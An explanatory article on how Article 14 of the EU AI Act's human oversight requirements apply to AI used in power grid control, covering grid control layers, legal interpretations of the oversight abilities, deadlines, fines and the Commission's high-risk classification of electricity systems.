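# Human oversight of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure: the EU AI Act and the control of power grids

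## How a power grid is run, and what a human overseer could do in it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system in use, with the knowledge and power to disregard, correct or stop it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. These systems face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, and they include some that help run electricity grids. How much an overseer could do depends on what the grid needs and how quickly. Some grid control decisions take a tenth of a second, others take most of a day, and machines took over the quickest ones long ago.

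### What the control room keeps within limits

Large power stations, wind farms and solar farms feed electricity into high-voltage lines, which run at up to 400 kilovolts (kV) in most of Europe. Lower-voltage distribution networks carry it on to homes and firms. A company called a transmission system operator, such as Elia in Belgium or Fingrid in Finland, runs the high-voltage grid and keeps it stable. The operators who staff its control room work from consoles and often a large video wall. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets common European rules for their work. It requires each company to monitor its power flows, voltages, frequency, generation, consumption and remaining reserves in real time.

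Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Alternating current in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, and because the grid itself stores almost no energy, generation has to equal consumption at every moment. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole interconnected area. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which deepens the shortage. Under the regulation, the standard band in Continental Europe is 50 hertz plus or minus 0.05.

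Line flows are harder to control. Power divides among all available paths according to the electrical properties of the lines, so a sale of wind power from north to south may load a line far to the east. Too much current overheats a line. Engineers call a line congested when its flow exceeds what it can safely carry, or would exceed it after a fault. Operators can relieve congestion with a topology action, switching lines or busbar connections (the junctions inside a substation) so that power takes other paths. They can also use redispatch, paying some power plants to produce more and others less.

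Voltage, unlike frequency, differs from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Low voltage can lead to collapse, and high voltage damages equipment or causes it to disconnect. The normal range on a 400 kV grid in Continental Europe is 360 to 420 kV. To keep voltage in this range, operators switch reactors (coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage) and capacitors (which supply reactive power and raise the voltage), or ask power plants to adjust their reactive power.

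These remedies interfere with one another. Operators sometimes take a line out of service to lower the voltage, but EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that this leaves the generators that hold the voltage steady electrically further from the places that need them. EPRI is an American research institute for the power industry, and two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored the review. Their sponsorship matters more for its comments on the 2025 blackout than for its account of ordinary control-room practice.

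### Surviving the loss of any single element

Lightning, a fallen tree or a cracked insulator can disable a line without warning. Operators therefore run the grid so that it would keep working if any one element failed, a rule known as the N-1 criterion. Under the European Commission's definition, the elements still operating after a failure must handle the new situation without breaching their limits.

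Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). If each carries 600 MW, both are within their limits, but the failure of one would put 1,200 MW on the other. On the strictest reading, the pair may therefore carry only 1,000 MW in total, half their combined capacity. But a line can tolerate a moderate overload for a limited time, and the regulation lets the company count on that tolerance if its operators have prepared a remedy and can carry it out before the time runs out. A faster or better remedy is worth money because it lets the same lines carry more on an ordinary day.

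A computer checks compliance through a simulation called contingency analysis. It starts from the present state of the grid, removes the elements on a list one at a time, and calculates the resulting flows and voltages. Companies must run the analysis at least every 15 minutes. If any failure on the list would breach a limit even after the available remedies, the grid is in the "alert state", even though all measured values are still within limits. An actual breach puts it in the "emergency state". Much of what operators respond to is therefore a predicted problem, so they depend on the model used to predict it.

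### Layers of control, from milliseconds to a day

Protection relays are the fastest layer. A relay measures current and voltage, detects a short circuit and opens a circuit breaker to isolate it. If the fault lasts too long, nearby power plants fall out of step with the rest of the grid. *Best protection practices for HV EHV AC transmission system*, guidance from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, puts this critical time at usually less than 150 milliseconds. Modern equipment can generally clear a fault in under 100 milliseconds. Fingrid's *Relay protection of the main grid and customer connections* gives 100 milliseconds as the limit for short circuits on the Finnish 400 kV grid, with a backup that acts at about 250 milliseconds if a breaker sticks. Engineers calculate the relay settings and simulate thousands of faults beforehand.

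When a power station fails, the grid's frequency falls and other plants respond within seconds. Each plant measures the frequency and changes its output in proportion to the deviation, without waiting for a message from a control room. In Continental Europe, the plants' combined reserve must cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW and be fully active within 30 seconds. This reserve stops the fall but does not bring the frequency back to 50 hertz. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic devices cut off blocks of consumers.

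A central controller at each grid company then restores the balance. It works from a single number, the control error of its area:

control error = (P − P₀) + K × (f − f₀)

Here P is the power that the area actually exports, P₀ the planned export, f the measured frequency, f₀ the target frequency, and K a fixed number of megawatts per hertz. If an area planned to export 500 MW but exports 400, while the frequency is 0.02 hertz low and K is 2,000, the error is −100 − 40, so the area is 140 MW short. If the failed power station is in a neighbouring area instead, the local plants respond to the low frequency and exports rise above plan. The two terms then have opposite signs and roughly cancel, so the controller has little to correct. The controller must be proportional-integral, which means that it reacts to both the present error and the error accumulated over time. Even a small persistent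 shortage therefore keeps pushing the output up until the error is gone.

This loop runs without human approval. Elia's *Automatic Frequency Restoration Process (aFRR/R2)* describes power plants receiving a new set-point every four seconds, with full delivery within five minutes. A shared European platform recalculates at the same interval which plants can supply the energy most cheaply. Grid companies use a manual reserve for larger or longer imbalances. According to ENTSO-E's *European balancing platforms frequently asked questions*, this reserve requires a decision by each grid company and arrives within 12.5 minutes.

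Topology actions, reactor switching and redispatch take minutes to hours. Opening a breaker by remote control is quick, but working out whether to open it takes longer, and a gas-fired plant may need hours to start. Operators also commonly pause between actions because distribution transformers and consumers' equipment adjust with a delay. According to EPRI, contingency analysis typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, and if operators switch several elements between two runs instead of pausing, the latest results no longer match the state of the grid, which may be at high risk without anyone knowing.

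Planners simulate the next day using forecasts of demand and generation and the list of lines out for maintenance. If voltage support looks inadequate, they order power plants to run even though the market would have left them idle. Some companies repeat the exercise about four hours before real time.

| Layer | Typical time | Human decision when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | About 0.1 seconds | None |
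| Automatic frequency response | Full effect within 30 seconds | None |
| Automatic restoration of balance | New orders every 4 seconds, full effect within 5 minutes | None; staff monitor the loop |
| Manual restoration reserve | Full effect within 12.5 minutes | Operator calls for the reserve |
| Switching and redispatch | Minutes to hours | Operator chooses the action |
| Day-ahead planning | Hours to a day beforehand | Planner chooses the programme |

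The division between automatic and manual control has changed before, and it differs between countries. EPRI reports that the French grid company has automated the switching of roughly half of its reactors and capacitors. Spain switched most of its own by hand at the time of the 2025 blackout. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. Operators could not have switched them that quickly by hand. Nobody proposes to give the relays' work back to people. The open question is which further decisions to automate, and whether to use a fixed rule, a formula like the one above, a program that searches for the cheapest solution, or a controller that has learned its behaviour from data.

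### Where the person stands

Human involvement takes several forms, which differ in when the person can act. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves or chooses the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Human command is the power to decide whether the company uses the system, for which tasks, and when to withdraw it.

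In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) match modes of human oversight to tasks in critical infrastructure. They would leave instantaneous stabilisation to machines, because people are too slow, and put a human on the loop in steady operation. A person would have to approve reconfiguring the grid or restoring service beforehand. They reserve "human in command" for crises, when people would set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation. This is a narrower role than deciding whether to have the system at all. In this position paper, they argue from standards and earlier literature and do not test any of these assignments on operators.

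Sorting by task also hides that one task can contain several decisions. An operator who calls for manual reserve decides how much power the area needs. The platform's algorithm then picks the suppliers without a human in the loop.

A person on the loop can help only if there is time to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and act. Relays act too fast for this. Staff also can't catch a single bad order from the restoration controller, which sends one every four seconds, but they can see an error that grows over several minutes and step in. Human command has no such time limit. Engineers exercise it even over relays when they choose the settings, and grid companies must review their protection strategy at least every five years.

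### Three things "understanding" can mean

An overseer needs knowledge as well as the power to act, and people who say that an overseer must understand a system may mean quite different kinds of knowledge.

They may mean knowing how the controller computes its actions. The restoration controller is very clear in this respect, because an engineer with the measurements and the settings can recompute any of its orders. But a controller trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a reward. Its behaviour typically depends on a great many numerical weights that nobody chose individually, and an engineer can read every weight and still be unable to say why the controller opened a particular breaker.

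Knowing where a system is reliable and where it fails is separate from understanding how it works. The rule for cutting off consumers is easy to understand, since it disconnects a certain block when frequency falls below a certain threshold. Yet EPRI reports that in major events over the past five years, such schemes have increasingly disconnected less load than expected. Possible explanations include changed patterns of consumption and the spread of small generators on local networks. In Brazil in 2023, the operators' simulation tools used standard physics but inaccurate models of wind and solar plants, and the operators did not know how exposed the grid was. One 500 kV line tripped, others followed, and about 30 million people lost power. Extensive testing can also show where a machine fails even if its inner workings stay obscure, provided that the tests resemble the conditions it will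 meet.

Finally, understanding may mean being able to judge one particular output. An operator who receives a proposed switching plan can simulate it to see whether flows and voltages stay within limits, without knowing how the plan was produced. Operators already check their own unplanned actions this way in normal conditions, though in an emergency there may be no time. Errors in the grid model can make the check wrong, and a plan that passes may still be much worse than another that nobody proposed. Experience helps, but EPRI warns that operators built their intuitions on grids full of large spinning generators, and that those intuitions are an incomplete guide to grids where much of the power comes through electronic converters.

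Engineers can spend months studying how a controller works and how reliable it is before the company switches it on. An overseer has to judge an output before it takes effect, which leaves no time with a relay, minutes with a switching plan and perhaps a whole evening with the next day's schedule. Anyone overseeing a machine that acts within seconds can therefore rely only on what people learned beforehand.

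## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 mostly concerns work that must be finished before an AI system goes into use. The provider must do most of that work. A provider is an organisation that builds or commissions a system, then supplies it to others or starts using it, under its own name. A deployer is an organisation, such as a grid company, that uses the system under its authority. A grid company that commissions software and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. The article covers only high-risk systems, which in electricity supply are certain safety components, meaning parts that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

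### Paragraphs 1 to 3: design, aim and measures

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text after the amendments of July 2026, which left this article unchanged. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A natural person is a human being, not a company. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) explains that the 2021 proposal left unclear whether overseers had to be natural persons, because it gave some oversight tasks to the system's "user", who could be a company. Under the final wording, a second computer program that checks the first cannot be the overseer.

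Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management and accuracy. Parliament wanted to add risks to the environment, but the negotiators left them out. Financial loss is not listed either, so the aim covers a controller that could black out a hospital but not one that only wastes a few million euros on needless redispatch.

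Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a control room, a switch back to manual control would be a built-in measure, and a rule that an experienced operator must be on shift would be a measure for the grid company to carry out. Griesel and Matschak see a weakness in this division of labour. If the provider chooses badly, the deployer's staff cannot oversee the system well, yet the provider need only give "due consideration" to the knowledge it can expect of them and has no duty to find out what they know.

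### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 breaks effective oversight down into abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants;
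- (c) to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- (d) to decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the list a loose collection without much structure. They point out that item (e) mentions a "stop" button, while item (a) leaves a great deal of room for interpretation. They also find item (b) out of place, because automation bias is only one of many psychological problems that affect overseers, including exhaustion and hindsight bias. The item requires only awareness of automation bias, which may or may not protect overseers from it.

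For a grid company, item (d) may be the most demanding. If operators can decide "in any particular situation" not to use a system, they need another way to run the grid at that moment, and enough practice to use it. Operators can also only partly reverse what the system does. They can close a breaker that it has opened, but they cannot undo the outage in between.

Item (e) changed during the negotiations. Critics of the 2021 proposal objected that stopping a machine can be more dangerous than letting it run. Griesel and Matschak give the example of automated monitoring of a patient's vital signs during an operation. The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring the system to halt "in a safe state". Parliament had gone further and proposed an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risk or worsen the system's performance by accepted technical standards.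 The negotiators dropped that exception, a decision that Griesel and Matschak find hard to understand. A provider might still argue that a stop button is not "appropriate" for a particular controller, but the legislators' decision to leave out the exception weakens that argument.

### From "fully" to "properly"

The 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. In 2023 Parliament proposed a "sufficient" understanding instead. The final wording is "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". According to Griesel and Matschak, lawmakers relaxed the requirement because nobody could completely understand a system that acts partly on its own.

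"Properly" lowers the degree of understanding required, and "relevant" narrows its range. The second change matters a good deal for grids, because even fifty circuit breakers, each open or closed, allow about a million billion configurations, and no company could test its controller in all of them. Under the final wording, overseers need to know how the controller behaves in conditions relevant to its purpose and risks, such as storms, maintenance outages or the loss of a data feed. An operator who knows only that the controller "usually works" would still fall short of this standard, because they would not properly understand its limitations.

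But both versions require overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations. Even the 2021 text, with its strict "fully", did not mention how the system arrives at an output. The softer wording therefore does not settle whether overseers must understand the system's reasoning.

### How far the qualifiers reach

Sterz and colleagues read the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in this paragraph to mean that which measures a provider must implement, and how fully, depends on the case. If an AI system acted as quickly as a protection relay, no person could override an individual output before it took effect, so the provider would argue that this part of item (d) is not appropriate.

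A provider could not use proportionality to escape oversight altogether, because paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires, without qualification, that people can effectively oversee the system. Parliament had proposed including proportionality in that paragraph, but the negotiators moved it to paragraph 3, where it governs the choice of oversight measures. Sterz and colleagues treat effective oversight as a minimum that those measures must reach. Griesel and Matschak add that every system under Article 14 is high-risk by definition, so a proportionality test will rarely justify weak oversight.

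They also expect the requirements to rise with the degree of automation. This is difficult in practice on a power grid, because the more a controller does by itself, and the faster it does it, the less a person can contribute while it runs. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which advised it before the 2021 proposal, had suggested that intensive testing could make up for limited human supervision. Article 14 does not provide for this substitution, though it may be sensible engineering. A provider that relied on it would have to argue that testing, together with whatever people can still do, amounts to effective oversight.

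This flexibility creates uncertainty because the Act does not define "appropriate", "proportionate" or "context". Griesel and Matschak doubt that such open rules suit high-risk systems. Sterz and colleagues expect technical standards to remove some of the uncertainty, but following a standard creates only a presumption of compliance. In a dispute, the courts would have to decide what "effectively" means.

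### Instructions, staff and built-in limits

An overseer learns about a system's limits largely from the provider's documentation. Article 13, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions for use that cover its capabilities, limitations and human oversight measures. Some contents are required only "where applicable", including a description of the system's technical means of explaining its output. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques for this purpose, such as methods that estimate which inputs contributed most to a particular result.

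Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A trainee who needs a manager's permission to override the system would not qualify. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Because it may have to suspend the system, a grid company has another reason to keep a working alternative.

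Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Griesel and Matschak note that the article does not specify how many qualified people a company needs or whether it may hand oversight to a third party. Parliament had proposed a stricter version that would have required deployers to ensure that overseers had the necessary resources, but the final text refers to "support" instead of resources.

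Under Recital 73, high-risk systems should also, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that they cannot override, and should respond to their human operators. Recitals are the introductory passages of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but are not binding on their own. A voltage controller might, for example, be unable to issue any order that would take a substation above 420 kV. Such a limit works however fast the controller acts. It is harder to say whether it also counts as human oversight, because that depends on the role Article 14 gives the person.

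### Must people be able to interpret the machine's reasoning?

Under paragraph 4, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand where it is reliable (item a) and judge its outputs (item c). AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, interprets the article as also requiring them to understand how the system reaches its results. Its guide for companies states that a system's design must allow people to interpret its "reasoning mechanisms and results". AESIA argues that people cannot monitor a system unless they understand how it works, and cannot understand it unless it is transparent.

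AESIA's guide recommends that explanations suit the reader, so that a doctor and a software technician receive different accounts of the same insulin pump. Explanations should also include counterfactuals, which show what change in the input would have changed the output. The guide also proposes a "forced error mode", in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its overseers notice. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA presents it as practical help until European standards are ready.

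Sterz and colleagues read the article more narrowly. They say the provider must enable the overseer to understand the system's limitations, monitor it and interpret its results, but not necessarily to know all its details. aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, another guide for engineers, likewise describes the duty in terms of monitoring a system, avoiding over-reliance and understanding outputs.

The wording favours the narrower reading. Item (a) concerns capacities and limitations, item (c) concerns output, and no item mentions reasoning. Item (c) refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that it does not require every system to be interpretable. Article 13 requires information about a system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable", so its drafters evidently expected some high-risk systems to have none. AESIA's premise is also too strong, because an operator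 can notice that something has gone wrong without knowing how a tool works, by comparing the line flows it predicted with those the grid company later measures.

AESIA still has a point, because the abilities in items (a) and (c) may sometimes require knowledge of the system's reasoning, even though the article does not require it for its own sake. Overseers must be able to detect "unexpected performance", so they need to know what to expect. For the controller that restores the grid's balance, they can work this out from a short formula. For a learned controller, they need tests or some insight into what the controller responds to. If the tests cover storms poorly, that insight may be the only way to predict how the controller will behave in one. Overseers must also interpret outputs correctly. An operator may understand an instruction to open a certain breaker but misjudge how good it is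 without knowing whether the tool was minimising cost or overloads, or which failures it considered.

The choice between the readings matters most for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. If AESIA is right, the provider of a controller whose numerical weights nobody can interpret would struggle to comply, however well the controller performed in tests. On the narrower reading, the provider could comply by documenting where the controller fails and giving operators a way to check its proposals.

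Sterz and colleagues find that paragraph 4 covers the system's output but not its input, a gap that neither reading fills. An overseer who cannot see that a measurement is wrong may have no reason to distrust a plan based on it. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for the input data under its control, but this duty falls on the company and does not ensure that the person at the console can see the data.

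### On the loop or in it

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an AI system's actions in advance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, go further and argue that the oversight it describes is by nature a role on the loop. They base the distinction on the person's causal role. Every decision must pass through a person in the loop, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. A tool that carries out a plan only once the operator approves it has a human in the loop. If it carries out the plan unless the operator objects within five minutes, the human is on the loop, even though the screens may look much the same.

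Baum and Laux argue that someone whose click is necessary for a process is a component of it. Overseeing the process is a separate job, and whoever does it must be prepared for it and in a position to monitor and intervene. They contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". On its wording, that rule concerns whether a human took part, and someone who approves every output without thinking has taken part without overseeing the process.

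The legislative history gives this some support. A 2020 Commission white paper listed prior human validation as one possible form of oversight, but Griesel and Matschak observe that the Act does not require it. Paragraph 5 of Article 14 is stronger evidence. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. Article 14 requires approval before action only in this case, although the legislators could have required it more widely.

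Yet Article 14 does not exclude a human in the loop. Item (b) mentions systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, and the people who use them must have the same abilities as other overseers. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone who takes part in every decision may lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They propose an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation, or displays that show where the person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They also state that they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so "on the loop" is their classification and not the legislators'. The text supports the more modest conclusion that Article 14 does not generally require a human to approve each action, and that such approval is not enough by itself to satisfy it.

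In Baum and Laux's account, people can oversee very fast systems by setting limits in advance. Nobody can correct a car's emergency braking as it happens, but a person can adjust the distance at which it triggers, look at how it performs and adjust it again. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement and count it as a form of being on the loop. People can also oversee a system's results in aggregate. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, gives the example of software that sets pay rises. The overseer would ensure that the results as a whole kept to a defined level of parity, without examining single decisions.

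It is unclear whether limits set in advance would satisfy Article 14 on their own. According to Baum and Laux, the answer depends on whether someone is also prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene. Paragraph 1 requires oversight during use, and recital 73 combines built-in constraints with responsiveness to the operator. Limits that engineers set before launch and never reviewed would probably fall short. A grid company would have a better case if its engineers reviewed the controller's record and could tighten the limits or withdraw it from use.

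### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues try to supply the definition of effectiveness that the Act lacks. They start from the aim in paragraph 2, reducing risk, and argue that a person can achieve it only if four conditions hold: an action exists that would avert the risk, and the person knows about that action, is able to carry it out and wants to.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Closest match in the Act |
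|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects | Items (d) and (e); authority under Article 26 |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Items (a) and (c), partly (b); competence and training under Article 26 |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and follow through, which includes staying attentive | Items (d) and (e), partly (b) |
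| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | No direct equivalent |

Each condition is necessary. An operator who understands the situation well still has no causal power if the stop button does not work. Time pressure can remove two conditions at once. An operator with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to choose well, and if an override is possible for only a fraction of a second, the operator may not be able to press the button in time.

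The Act does least to support the overseer's self-control and intentions. Items (d) and (e) give the overseer the means to act but do nothing to keep anyone alert during an uneventful night shift. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of self-driving vehicles so dull to supervise that a normal person's mind wanders. They also warn about conflicting roles. A recruiter who must both find the best candidates and guard against unfairness may neglect the second task when it interferes with the first. A grid operator whose managers monitor redispatch costs could face a similar conflict when the system proposes a cheap but risky plan. Accountability can also backfire, since people who must file a report whenever they override the system may avoid overriding it.

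The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and the paper does not test them on overseers. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and power vague, because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge and power from overseeing a university admissions tool. They also don't specify how much effectiveness is enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the conditions, drawing on workshops and research into job design. It suggests that designers cannot rule out ill will among overseers but can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

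The legal scholar Melanie Fink derives similar requirements from the text of the law. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), her chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act groups these requirements under three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment. The first two correspond roughly to causal power and epistemic access. Fink treats working conditions as a separate marker, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat them as influences on their four conditions. For a control room, the legal assessment would then include staffing, alarms and workload.

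Fink cautions in the chapter against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. In a podcast about the same research, Fink argued that officials may be formally accountable for a decision without the understanding or time to influence it, which sets them up for failure. In Fink's view, people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output and are better at giving those affected a hearing. That strength is of little use in power grids. Fink's research concerns public authorities such as tax offices and border guards, which can hear the people their decisions affect. A grid overseer dealing with a line overload has no one to hear, and is left largely with the checking that Fink considers a human weakness.

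An authority checking whether oversight is effective could ask for documents or for evidence that it works in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of the overseers at work. The authority would need a trial to find out whether operators press a stop button when they should, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

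### Duties to individuals that exclude infrastructure

Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain financial deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page shows an exception for systems in point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That point covers critical infrastructure, which the law firm Freshfields confirms includes safety components in the supply of electricity. For these systems, a grid company therefore does not have to produce the assessment, which would describe how it will implement human oversight, or notify the authority of the results.

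Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows an exception for systems under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure, probably because grid software seldom makes decisions about particular people. But it could help choose which districts lose power in a shortage. A resident who depended on a medical device at home would have no right under Article 86 to learn why their district lost power. Article 14 still applies to such a system, and the resident's health is among the interests the overseer has to protect.

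### Fines and dates

Providers must comply with Article 14 because Article 16 obliges them to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations*. Under Article 99, breaches of the provider's duties in Article 16 or the deployer's in Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

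These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, which include those in electricity supply. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The duties were postponed partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the standard on human oversight.

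## Which grid systems the Commission counts as high-risk

Article 14 applies to a grid company's software only if the software is an AI system as the Act defines it and is high-risk. Annex III describes the high-risk class that matters for electricity in a single line. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed attempt to apply that line. The guidelines will not be binding even after adoption, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but providers and national authorities will probably start from them.

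### When grid automation is AI at all

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Inference is the important requirement, since under Recital 12 the definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules defined by people alone.

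The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, which probably excludes much of the automation already running on the grid. Conventional protection relays and the controller that restores an area's power balance follow settings and a formula that engineers chose. A controller trained by reinforcement learning meets the requirement because it learns its behaviour in training. A program that searches for the cheapest redispatch is harder to classify, because it finds the solution itself but works from an objective and constraints that people wrote.

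The Commission published separate guidelines on the definition in 2025. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the Commission warns in them against applying the definition mechanically and gives no exhaustive list of AI systems. It includes one energy example, a system that estimates consumption from smart-meter data, weather forecasts and consumers' behaviour.

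Whether the Act covers a machine therefore depends on how its behaviour was determined, not on its speed or the damage it could do. A conventional relay can cut off a district in a tenth of a second and still fall outside the Act. If a manufacturer replaced the relay's settings with a trained neural network, the same circuit breaker could come under Article 14. But rules written by people can perform badly too, as the schemes for cutting off consumers have shown.

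### The safety-component test

Article 6(2) makes the uses listed in Annex III high-risk, with some exceptions. Point 2 of the annex covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, gas, water and heating supply as well as road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the Commission's reading as three conditions that must all hold. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of these kinds of infrastructure, and a member state must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a 2022 EU directive.

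The designation requirement means that the same software can be high-risk at one grid company and not at its neighbour. National transmission companies are more obvious candidates for designation than small local distributors. Electricity producers, market operators and storage companies can also be designated. A company need not tell software suppliers that a state has designated it. The European Commission suggests that the company can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchase contracts, without giving the reason.

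The 2026 amendment did change the definition of a safety component. The definition has two alternatives: the component fulfils a safety function, or its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, kept both but added three rules:

- A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
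- Under Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component all the same.

Lawmakers explained in the regulation's recitals that the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. For grids, the change narrows the test of purpose but largely preserves the test of consequences. A controller that its provider describes as a way to save money still counts as high-risk if its malfunction could cut power to a hospital. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the test of consequences can catch systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. Article 6(1b), unlike the definition,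 doesn't mention property, so it is unclear how it would treat an optimisation tool whose failure could destroy a transformer but not hurt anyone.

Recital 55 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*) describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly. They "directly protect" the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but the infrastructure can function without them. Its examples are water pressure monitoring systems and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

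This wording suggests a guard fitted to a machine rather than the machine's own controls. Taken literally, it would have the odd result that an optional alarm could count as a safety component, while a controller the grid could not run without would be excluded. However, the articles contain no such limit, and a recital cannot override them.

The Commission relies heavily on the word "directly". McCann FitzGerald lists six safety functions from the draft, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, detecting urgent maintenance needs, preventing or limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another system that performs a safety function. Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise are not covered.

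### The electricity examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page gives nine examples for electricity, only two of them high-risk.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Relates to critical functions |
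| Demand forecasting to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Assistant that predicts consumption and gives recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Outage warnings sent to the control room | No | One precaution among several; does not act by itself |
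| Anomaly detection for later improvements, or checked by an operator | No | Enriches decision-making; no direct safety function |
| Cybersecurity monitoring | No | Separate from the systems that control the grid |
| Checking images of installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

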